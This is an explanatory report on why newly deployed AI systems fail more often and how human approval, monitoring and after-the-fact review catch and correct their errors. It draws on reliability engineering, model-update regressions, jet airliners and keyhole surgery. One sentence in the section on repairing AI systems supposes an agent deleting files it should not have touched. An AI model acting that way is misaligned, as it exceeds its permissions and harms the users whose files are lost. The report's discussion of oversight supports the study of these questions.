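# Human supervision of AI systems in early deployment: why new systems fail more, and how people are meant to catch and correct the failures

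## What close supervision of a new AI system involves

Close supervision of an AI system in early deployment means having people check, watch or correct it more closely than they expect to once it has matured. In a pilot in the US state of Utah, for example, the health company Doctronic offers an AI system that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician at first reviews each renewal the system recommends before it reaches a pharmacist, and the system may send renewals on its own only after it has met the benchmarks in the company's agreement with the state. Robotaxi companies similarly put a safety driver, who is ready to intervene, at the controls of a self-driving car. Some software firms require their AI agents, which take actions in other programs as well as answering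 questions, to ask the user before changing a file.

### Four claims behind the practice

The reasoning is familiar from any workplace where a senior colleague reads a newcomer's work. An AI system is new, so it will make more mistakes now than later. Someone can stand by, spot the mistakes and put them right, and can step back when the system has built up a good record. That reasoning contains four claims:

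- New systems fail more often than mature ones.
- People notice the failures.
- People can act on a failure before it does harm.
- Supervision can shrink once enough evidence of good performance has accumulated.

Any of these can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that new systems fail more is about the failure rate, the number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per decision. If a system failed at the same rate in its third year as in its first month, a supervisor might still be worth the money, but there would be no reason to concentrate supervision at the start or to expect it to end.

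The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the supervisor notices. Even a qualified supervisor can have a low catch rate because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

Whether a supervisor can prevent harm depends as much on the time available as on the supervisor. A bank that finds a fraudulent payment the next day may still be able to reverse it. A driver who sees the car turning into oncoming traffic has only a moment to respond, and noticing the error does little good without a quick enough reaction.

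Staged release means deploying a system in steps, each with less supervision or wider use than the last and each conditional on results. It relies on the claim that a good record can justify less supervision, but a clean record in one range of operating conditions, the situations a system meets in use, can be a poor guide to another. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on someone inside who can take over when rain reduces the system's visibility or a sensor fails. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, the plan no longer works, even though the software has not changed.

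### Three forms of supervision

People can supervise a system's decisions before they take effect, while the system is carrying them out, or afterwards. Supervisors have to do very different things in each case.

In human-in-the-loop supervision, a person such as the Utah physician must approve the system's action before it takes effect. The system waits for the decision, so the reviewer is under less time pressure. But the reviewer must judge each proposal independently, even though most are probably sound, and needs enough information and authority to reject it. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations put a person into an automated process as a formality. That person merely approves what the computer has already settled and supplies only a "veneer of human oversight".

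The work also grows with every decision the system makes. In the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, which came out of an international meeting in May, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. They also report that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, have named approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve them without reading. One remedy is to ask for approval only at the points that matter. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond a boundary the user has set.

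In on-the-loop supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or override it. This is how pilots supervise automatic flight guidance and nurses supervise infusion pumps. The supervisor must stay attentive even when nothing goes wrong for long periods, keep track of what the system is doing, and intervene quickly when the situation changes. Aircraft and pumps also have fixed limits, such as permitted altitudes or dose ranges, that reduce what the supervisor has to watch for. But as Manheim and Homewood point out, miscommunication and alert fatigue still lead to failures.

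Monitoring a system helps only if people can also intervene. Bengio and colleagues say that people must be able, at any point, to pause, redirect or stop an agent and to reverse what it has done, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires that the person overseeing a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or comparable control, and to disregard or reverse its output.

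A person cannot effectively supervise some systems by watching them run, even with a good way to stop them. Manheim and Homewood give two examples: the electronics that control fuel injection in a car engine, which run too fast for anyone to follow, and a language model changing the code of a large program. With the language model, speed is less of a problem than understanding the changes, since even the program's own developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. Automated tests can check such a change, but Manheim and Homewood think a person watching it happen adds nothing meaningful.

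Retrospective review means checking all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. The reviewer has time to think and consult others, but needs records good enough to show that something went wrong and some way of undoing it. This works well for bank fraud. Other errors are harder to detect because they affect the records themselves. For example, predictive policing software directs patrols to districts where it expects crime, the patrols record more crime because they are there, and the records then appear to confirm the forecast. Even when nobody can reverse the harm, review gives managers a reason to reduce risks in advance, helps them avoid repeating a failure, and can warn other firms.

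A single product can combine several forms of supervision. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, asked the user to confirm before it took actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch actively while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often call all of this "human oversight". Manheim and Homewood think the phrase blurs a difference that matters in practice. They divide "supervision" into control and oversight. Control happens before or during operation, as part of running the system, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of management and policy. It involves detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid them in future.

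The division between control and oversight follows older work on company boards, which separates the power to start, limit or end an action from the job of monitoring what other people do. A board may monitor its managers diligently and still be unable to stop a particular transaction. Similarly, a hospital may have oversight of a new AI system's prescriptions because it audits them each month, but have no control over them when they go out.

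Approval beforehand is therefore a form of control, provided that the approver actually exercises judgement, and retrospective review is oversight. Watching with the power to stop combines the two, because the supervisor can detect a problem and stop the system to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood conclude from such cases that oversight can prevent failures only if it leads to control. Software that flags unusual behaviour to an engineer helps prevent failures only if the engineer can act on the warning. Testers who attack a system before release to find weaknesses protect the public only if someone fixes what they find or restricts the system until it is fixed.

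Where to draw the line between an AI system and its human oversight is partly a choice. Management can describe a production line with a human inspector at the end as an automated line plus separate oversight, or as one system with a person in the loop. The inspector does the same work either way, but the description affects who answers for the inspection and how the factory runs it. Manheim and Homewood therefore ask developers to state, for each risk, what the human does and when, what conditions make that feasible, how it could fail, and how often someone will re-examine the arrangement. In their view, saying that a human is in the loop does not show that supervision is meaningful.

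Manheim and Homewood's paper is a critical review of concepts and literature, so it is a guide to the conditions supervision must meet, not to how often real programmes meet them. One condition is that supervisors understand a system well enough to recognise its failures, and the paper is hopeful mainly about limited, well-understood systems. This condition is hard to meet in early deployment, because people have had the least chance to learn how a new system fails. Supervisors may therefore be least equipped when supervision seems most necessary.

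### How much harm supervision removes

The first three claims fit into one line of arithmetic:

harmful failures = failure rate × (1 − catch rate × share of caught errors corrected in time)

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions, and its supervisor notices half of them and corrects 80% of those in time. The supervisor then corrects 40 errors, and by the formula, 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 60 still cause harm. Supervision has removed 40% of the harm.

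The share of failures a supervisor prevents is the share caught multiplied by the share of those corrected in time, so a weakness in either limits what the other can achieve. In the example, the supervisor catches 50 of 100 failures and corrects 80% of those in time, which leaves 60 harmful failures. Correcting every caught failure in time would still leave 50, while catching every failure but correcting only 80% in time would leave 20. Engineers can also reduce harm by repairing the system. If they halved the failure rate, 30 harmful failures would remain with the same supervisor. Without the repair, the supervisor would have to catch 87.5% of failures instead of 50% to get the same result.

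Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar product, coverage × detection × remediation, as a simple measure for organisations that have no better one. Coverage is the share of decisions that anyone looks at, which the catch rate does not show separately. If the reviewer in the example checked only one decision in ten, just as accurately and quickly as before, the catch rate would fall to 5% and 96 of the 100 errors would do harm. Sampling is still worth doing, because an error found in a sample can lead engineers to a fault that produces many others, and fixing that fault lowers the failure rate later.

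The formula simplifies by counting every uncorrected error as equally harmful, though wrongly renewing a blood-pressure tablet and missing a drug interaction plainly do different amounts of harm. It leaves out mistakes the supervisor introduces, such as refusing a renewal the patient needed. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, but the errors that get past the system's own safeguards may be the ones a person finds hard to see.

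A low catch rate can also make a system look ready for less supervision before it is. The supervisor in the example notices and logs only 50 of the 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions, so the log shows half the true error rate. The poorer the supervision, the larger this underestimate. A programme that measures readiness by how often clinicians agree with the AI runs the same risk if the clinicians agree too easily.

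### Who makes the case today

The argument for early supervision has wide backing. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them AI developers, government safety institutes and academics. In its companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers relax approval requirements as performance data show that agents are reliable, rather than fix the level of autonomy in advance, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They also recommend that organisations deploying agents match the degree of intervention to how risky, complex and reversible each action is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly describes its clinical pilots as leaving the supervised phase "on evidence, not on schedule".

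The Singapore report cites some evidence on how people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic measured the use of its deployed agents and found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Bengio and colleagues interpret this as oversight changing form as users gain experience. That interpretation is reasonable, but the finding is about how often people intervene and doesn't show how many errors they stop. The Singapore report lists research on where these practices remain effective in real use as a key priority.

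*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) uses self-driving cars as a model for supervising AI agents. Cruise control and lane-keeping required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Cars then learned to park themselves and change lanes on motorways, while the driver could disengage briefly but had to stay ready to take over. By the paper's account, the industry approached cars that need no human in most conditions only after years of supervised testing. It proposes that agents follow the same path in four stages. First, people make decisions with the AI's advice. Next, people and AI share the work. The AI then acts alone in a restricted setting under human review, and finally it acts independently while people govern it at the policy level. The paper recommends reducing human involvement only on the basis of "measurable improvements, not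 assumption".

The paper states this case clearly but asserts it more than it tests it. It offers self-driving as a success to imitate, and predicts that agents will mature faster than cars because digital feedback is quicker and the physical risks are lower. Neither point establishes that people supervising agents catch the errors, or that agents with good records stay reliable when the supervision ends. Some of the research it cites is about AI helping people, such as a study in which people made fewer mistakes in physical tasks like cooking when an AI guided them. That is evidence that AI advice is useful, but it has little bearing on human supervision of AI. A second paper by the same team, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), also sets out the scheme and works through the example of an agent that answers a company's customer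 emails. It presents the example as an illustration and states that it is not "a production deployment or empirical evaluation".

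## Why failure rates fall as a system is used and repaired

The case for concentrating supervision at the start depends on the failure rate falling over time. Reliability engineering, the study of how often products fail and why, explains a falling failure rate in two ways. Weak units can drop out of a population, or engineers can find and repair faults in the design. No copy of an AI model is weaker than another, so the failure rate falls only if someone repairs something or people change how they use the system.

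### The bathtub curve

Engineers often plot a product's failure rate against its age. For most products, the plot is shaped like a bathtub, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The rate starts high and drops quickly over the first weeks or months, the period of early-life failures. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's useful life and rises again when parts wear out.

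The initial drop can happen without any unit getting better. Suppose a factory ships 1,000 pumps, 100 of which have a bad seal. In each hour of use, a bad pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a sound one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. At first the average is about 11 failures per 10,000 pump-hours. After 500 hours nearly all the bad pumps have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 1.1. The rate has fallen tenfold, although each surviving pump is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was when new.

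Manufacturers use this effect in burn-in, running units before sale so that the weak ones fail in the factory. Burn-in may explain why most kinds of equipment in a 1982 US Navy study showed no early-life failures. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* attributes this to the Navy thoroughly testing and running in its ships and their components before they enter service.

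The same article reports that the full bathtub curve fits only 3–4% of equipment, based on the Navy study and two earlier aircraft studies. In one of the earlier studies, United Airlines sorted the failure-rate curves of its aircraft components into six patterns in the 1970s. Only 4% of the components followed the bathtub curve, and 89% had no wear-out period. The airline concluded that replacing complex parts at a fixed age usually did little for reliability. Scheduled overhauls could even make it worse by bringing early-life failures back into a system that had been running steadily.

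This criticism is mostly about the rise in failures at the end of the bathtub curve. Most of the airline equipment did have a high failure rate at the start, which matters for early supervision. But in one of the six patterns, the chance of failure was low when the part was new and then climbed quickly to a constant level.

Software has no physical parts that can be defective, but every copy of a program contains the same design faults. A fault causes a failure whenever someone supplies an input that triggers it. If nobody changes the program and people keep using it in the same way, it will fail as often in its tenth year as in its first. Reliability growth can lower the failure rate. Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*, describes this as the removal of design weaknesses from prototypes, in which engineers discover how a system fails,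 analyse the cause and correct it.

### Reliability growth as a curve

When engineers repair a system while testing it, the total number of failures often follows a simple formula, the Duane model:

N(t) = a × t^b

Here N(t) is the number of failures up to time t, a sets the scale, and b measures how quickly failures keep arriving. The failure rate at any moment is the speed at which N(t) is growing, which is its derivative:

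failure rate = a × b × t^(b − 1)

The failure rate falls with use if b is below 1, because the exponent is then negative. If b equals 1, the rate is constant and the repairs are not reducing it. If b is above 1, the rate rises.

If a system has had N(t) = 2 × t^0.5 failures after t thousand hours of use, its failure rate is 1/√t per thousand hours. After 1,000 hours it is failing once per 1,000 hours, and after 100,000 hours it is failing once per 10,000 hours, a tenfold improvement. By then it has failed 20 times, 18 of them after the first 1,000 hours. The next tenfold improvement would come at 10 million hours. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in use would have cut the rate only fourfold.

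The formula describes a pattern in past repairs but does not explain it. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, notes that no underlying theory lets engineers work out a and b in advance, so they have to fit the curve to past failures. Larry Crow later gave the model a statistical form, which the US Army was the first to use, but ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* says it is meant for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. The US Department of Defense's *MIL HDBK 189C*, a handbook on reliability growth, accordingly treats growth as something a programme has to plan and manage.

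The same approach can be applied to AI systems, and the results are mixed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a related model to the self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They measured disengagements per mile, counting exits from autonomous mode rather than crashes. The rate fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to decline slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Disengagements are a rough measure of failure because they partly reflect how cautious the test drivers are.

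### A worst-case limit

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives an upper limit on a program's failure rate without fitting a curve. The limit depends only on the number of faults in the program at release (N) and the hours of use since then (T). The British nuclear industry, whose engineers need to know how often a program could still fail after long use, funded the research.

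Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of r per hour, and engineers repair it after the first failure. The chance that the fault is still there after T hours is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is r × e^(−rT). The table gives this contribution for three faults after 10,000 hours.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
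|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |

Engineers have almost certainly removed a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that rarely causes one does little damage even if it remains. The worst case lies between them, at r = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(e × T). No fault can contribute more than that, whatever its actual rate, so for N faults:

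failure rate ≤ N / (e × T)

With 10 faults and 10,000 hours, the limit is 10 / (2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.00037 failures per hour. That is about one failure every 2,700 hours. After 100,000 hours, the limit would be ten times lower.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with real failure records. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct faults between them, most intervals between failures were longer than the worst case. The one interval that was far too short came from a faulty repair, which had little effect on later reliability. One generation of telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, but Bishop and Bloomfield think its best early figures probably came from testing before service, which may not match real use. Reliability was low again after long use, apparently because the manufacturer was installing exchanges at new sites,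 where different settings and patterns of use triggered previously unseen faults.

The limit depends on the assumptions that repairing one fault leaves the others unchanged, that people keep using the program in the same way, and that someone detects and corrects each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when these assumptions fail. If a repair introduces a new fault, time in use is counted from zero for that fault only. If people start using the program in a new way, reliability drops and then recovers as engineers find the faults that the new use exposes, which produces a saw-tooth pattern. If each fault has to cause several failures before anyone can diagnose it, the limit is multiplied by the number of failures needed. With 10 failures per diagnosis, the limit in the example would be 0.0037 per hour instead of 0.00037.

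### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

Bishop and Bloomfield expected their theory to fit best where software is simple and mass-produced and its faults are easy to diagnose. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots and agents, is mass-produced, but it isn't simple and its faults aren't easy to diagnose.

The number of faults in a language model is hard even to define. A programmer can often trace a failure in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together in training, and no single line causes a wrong answer. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of a program with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged. A model that makes errors on many different rare requests would come close to this case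 if engineers could correct the errors only one at a time.

Engineers have other ways to repair an AI system. Pan and colleagues count retraining the model as a repair, along with revising its instructions or tightening the checks that an action must pass before it takes effect. Some of these repairs resemble ordinary software fixes. If an agent has deleted files it should not have touched, engineers can prevent a recurrence by removing its permission to delete files, without changing the model. Retraining can correct a class of errors at once, but it also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere.

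Researchers call it a regression when a system gets something wrong that its earlier version got right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured regressions in models that judge search results. Each model graded how well a passage answered a query on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it matched a human assessor's. They changed only the model version and kept the instructions the same. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it matches their accuracy figures only as a share of all grades. On one of the two datasets, accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, and losing 28% of the correct grades would have left it at 40% or more.

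Regressions also occurred when the newer model was better overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, yet 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong. Small updates caused fewer regressions. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026, and in the last update, from 3.7 to 3.8, only 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong. This is some evidence that a line of models can become more stable as its developer refines it.

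Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found regressions in other kinds of work. They studied six updates to small, publicly downloadable models, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points with each update. In one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. They looked for a warning sign that would identify the broken answers, such as the new model's low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities it gave to each word, but no sign worked best for every task and update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and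 are much smaller than the leading ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer, larger models. But the 2026 commercial models that Yu and colleagues tested had the same problem.

### Why an update partly restarts the curve

An update to a learned system can thus add new faults while repairing old ones. Suppose the program with 10 faults has run for 10,000 hours, so its worst-case failure rate is 0.00037 per hour, and an update then adds three faults. After another 1,000 hours, the 10 old faults contribute at most 0.00033 per hour and the three new ones at most 0.0011. The total is about four times the limit before the update. The limit drops below its old value only after many more hours of use, and it won't if further updates keep arriving before then.

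Pan and colleagues therefore argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. When a developer changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents that the system consults, the affected parts need testing again. The company that runs an AI product may not control when these changes happen. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) points out that the provider of the underlying model can update it, so an agent built on that model never reaches a stable final state. Aircraft seem to have a similar problem. A columnist in Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* suggests that, for modern computerised aircraft, a "worn sawtooth" has replaced the bathtub curve.

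A new setting can have the same effect as an update. Yu and colleagues tried a second way of grading, in which the model first rated how well a passage answered a fixed list of questions. With that method, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy on both datasets, though the same replacement had caused the 28.0% loss with the simpler instructions. The update would have helped customers who used the question list but made a reliable system unreliable for those who used the simpler instructions, so neither group could have predicted its effect from the other's experience.

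Because every copy of a system is the same, a failure in one hospital can lead to a repair in all of them, and a thousand copies can gather in an hour the experience that a single copy would need six weeks to gather. But until the repair arrives, every copy makes the same mistake on the same input. For the same reason, a second copy is a poor check on the first. NIST calculates the reliability of a system by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying unless there is evidence of independence.

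### Failures that nobody sees

The hardest assumption to meet is that someone detects each failure. A crash is obvious, but a language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists silent failures among the problems that weaken AI agents in real use despite strong results in controlled experiments. Pan and colleagues describe how a silent failure could happen in a repair shop. An assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so nobody files a report.

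Inconsistent behaviour makes even a visible failure hard to repair. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models attempt each task five times. The tasks covered research with a web browser and files, and airline customer service. They devised twelve metrics to measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with rewording and technical faults, predicts when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe errors.

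Their metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The metric is deliberately separate from accuracy, because an agent that fails every time is still predictable.

All the models scored low on consistency of outcomes. Over 24 months of releases, up to mid-2026, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, while accuracy rose much more. Newer models did break the rules less often, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. The study used two benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what agents do, and it tested successive models in a laboratory rather than one product that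 a company repairs in service. It therefore cannot settle whether a well-run deployment would improve faster, but it shows that a more capable model is not automatically more reliable.

When a system behaves inconsistently, engineers may be unable to reproduce a reported failure. They may need several reports to find the cause, and Bishop and Bloomfield's limit rises when they do. Inconsistency can also make a useless repair look successful. An agent that fails one attempt in five will pass a single retest 80% of the time, even if the repair changed nothing.

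### Small error rates over long tasks

To finish a task, an agent may need to take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the task fails whenever any step does, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Alenezi's example is 95% per step, which gives a 36% chance of success after 20 steps.

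Real agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. Alenezi treats it as an upper limit on the success rate, because one error can lead to others. But when errors come in clusters, the formula can be too pessimistic. For example, if every step succeeded in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step failed in the other one, the success rate would be 99% per task as well as per step. Agents can also notice some of their own mistakes and try again.

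A supervisor who checks the work at intervals can also raise the success rate. If the supervisor catches and corrects half of the errors before they affect later steps, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and a 100-step task succeeds about 61% of the time instead of 37%.

It also matters whether a company reports failures per step or per task. Suppose engineers halve an agent's errors per step, from 1% to 0.5%, and users respond by giving it tasks three times as long. By the same calculation, its success rate per task falls from 37% to 22%, and a supervisor responsible for finished tasks will see a larger share of them fail.

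### Supervision as a source of failure reports

In reliability growth models, systems become more reliable because use exposes faults and engineers repair them, not simply because the systems get older. Supervisors therefore help improve a system as well as stop its errors from causing harm, since they are often best placed to tell engineers that an error occurred.

The catch rate thus affects the system's future as well as its present. Suppose that supervisors notice and report a share c of failures, that this share is the same for every fault, and that engineers repair a fault as soon as they receive a report. The reasoning behind Bishop and Bloomfield's limit then gives:

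failure rate ≤ N / (c × e × T)

For the program with 10 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.00037 failures per hour if supervisors report every failure, 0.00074 if they report half, and 0.0074, or about one failure every 136 hours, if they report one in twenty. A fault that supervisors never recognise will cause failures at the same rate for as long as the system runs.

Catching an error lowers a system's failure rate only if it leads to a repair. If a physician in Utah rejects an unsuitable renewal and writes the prescription by hand, that protects that patient, but the system will propose the same renewal for the next similar patient unless the rejection and the reason for it reach someone who can change the system. Reliability engineers have a standard procedure for this, called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI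 and add that each record should identify the version of the model and the tools it was using, so that engineers can compare failures before and after a repair. The records also need to include the number of tasks or hours the system was used, because a list of incidents alone can reveal causes but cannot show whether the failure rate is falling.

Failure reports become harder to interpret when supervision shrinks. The Navy's engineers knew that their records missed some failures, but they could still compare old equipment with new because they expected the missing reports to be spread evenly across equipment of all ages. That assumption fails in a staged release, where supervision shrinks at each stage, so the number of reported failures would drop even if the system never improved. One safeguard is to check a random sample of decisions equally thoroughly at every stage and judge the trend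 from that sample alone.

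## How earlier technologies behaved when they were new

People often defend close supervision of AI by pointing to older technologies that were dangerous when new and later became safe. That comparison requires failure rates, which are calculated from counts of both failures and use. Jet airliners and keyhole surgery have long records of both, while the records for nuclear reactors are patchier. Passenger lifts are mainly useful as an example of supervision that continued after it was no longer needed.

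### Jet airliners

Airlines first carried passengers by jet in 1952. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology and compares their rates of fatal accidents, meaning those that kill or seriously injure at least one person. It averages each rate over ten years because such accidents are too rare for a single year's rate to be reliable.

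| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

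The rates for generations 3 and 4 are for 2025. The rates for generations 1 and 2 come from the end of each series, which Airbus ends when a generation makes fewer than a million flights a year.

The newest jets have about one-sixtieth of the fatal accident rate of the first ones, but the table does not show how any generation performed when it was new. Airbus starts each series in the generation's tenth year of service, so the record for generation 4 begins in 1997. Airbus's data begin in 1958, so they omit the two crashes in 1954 that grounded the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports dramatic improvements in the fatal accident rate over the first decade of the jet age. That fits a pattern of early-life failures, but the figure covers all jets together, so it does not show how much of the improvement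 came from better aircraft and how much from crews getting used to them.

Regulation, training and safety culture improved along with technology, and Airbus credits all of them. The best evidence for the effect of design is that the kinds of accident designers tried to prevent fell sharply. Generation 3 introduced displays and warnings that help crews avoid flying a working aircraft into the ground, and its rate of such accidents is 87% lower than generation 2's. Generation 4's flight computers stop pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, and its rate of loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than generation 3's. Generations 3 and 4 both fly today under the same regulators, so regulation alone cannot explain why generation 3 has more than three times the fatal accident rate. Part of the gap may come from how airlines use the older aircraft. Two of the three fatal accidents that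 Airbus counted in 2025 involved cargo jets more than 30 years old. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights that year.

A new version of an established aircraft can have a higher accident rate than the old one. By Boeing's count, the 737 MAX has had 0.27 accidents per million departures that both destroyed the aircraft and killed someone, against 0.08 for the previous version of the 737. The Airbus A320neo has had 0.04, against 0.07 for the original A320 family. These figures rest on two accidents for the MAX and one for the A320neo. If the MAX were exactly as safe as its predecessor, there would still be about a 12% chance of two or more such accidents.

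Chance is a poor explanation for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though, because they shared a cause. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists the contributing factors as a sensor malfunction, faulty software, too little pilot training, a safety feature that Boeing sold as an optional extra, and a pilot manual that did not mention the software. Pilots were supposed to correct the errors of a system they had not been told about.

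Test pilots fly a new type before it carries passengers, so some early failures never appear in airline statistics. Boeing counts 42 fatal accidents on test, training, ferry and demonstration flights since 1959, none of them from 2016 to 2025. They killed 190 people on board. Not all of these flights involved new types, and an accident rate can't be calculated without the total number of such flights. Test pilots stop supervising a type once it is certified, but airline pilots continue to watch the automatic systems on every flight. Aviation has greatly reduced its failure rate while keeping this on-the-loop supervision. According to MITRE, teaching pilots what the automation could do and how to work with it significantly reduced crashes in the early days of automated flight.

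Even in aviation, the fatal accident rate depends on who is counting. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, while Airbus counted three. Unlike IATA, Airbus excludes turboprops. It also left out the June crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. By IATA's count, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025.

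### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching a video screen. When surgeons began to remove gallbladders this way in the late 1980s, the most serious new risk was cutting the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver. Surgeons mistook it for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder, partly because they could no longer feel the tissue and saw it from an unfamiliar angle.

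Nezhat, Page and colleagues (2026), in *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, put the rate of bile-duct injury in open surgery at under 0.2% of operations. Hospitals reported rates of 0.5–1.5% for keyhole surgery in the early 1990s. By the mid-2000s, a study of 156,958 keyhole operations in New York State found a rate of 0.08%, no worse than open surgery. Camran Nezhat pioneered video-assisted surgery, so he had little motive to exaggerate the early injuries. The 0.08% figure is less secure, because *Educational Scoring System in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives a range of 0.25–0.74% for major injuries alone. At the upper end of that range, keyhole surgery would have improved much less. The sources probably differ because they counted different injuries and found them in different ways.

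More direct evidence comes from individual surgeons, who injured patients more often when they were new to the operation. Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures* describes a Belgian survey in which the injury rate was 1.3% until a surgeon had done 50 of the operations and 0.35% afterwards. In another study, of more than 8,000 operations, a statistical model estimated that 90% of the injuries happened in each surgeon's first 30 cases. Experience with the procedure was the only significant predictor of injury, and the surgeon's age and type of hospital made no significant difference to how quickly surgeons learned. *Complications After Laparoscopic and Conventional Cholecystectomy* found a similar improvement across one whole hospital, where the rate of complications of all kinds fell from 13.3% in the first 30 operations to 7.5% in the next 40 and 2% in the 730 after that.

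Most surgeons learned the operation in courses lasting one to three days and then went back to operating on their own, at the stage when supervision would have been most useful. In response to deaths and complications, New York State issued guidelines on which surgeons hospitals should allow to perform it, and professional bodies recommended that newcomers start with carefully selected patients, supervised by an experienced surgeon, or proctor. Gibbs and Auerbach found that these recommendations were based more on common sense than on rigorous evidence.

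A small Japanese study compared eight surgeons who each did ten supervised operations with eight who had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's operations and 2% of the second group's. The study relied on the surgeons' own reports, and with eight surgeons in each group, differences in skill could account for part of the gap. But the surgeons without supervision also had more major complications in their first ten operations, when supervision should matter most.

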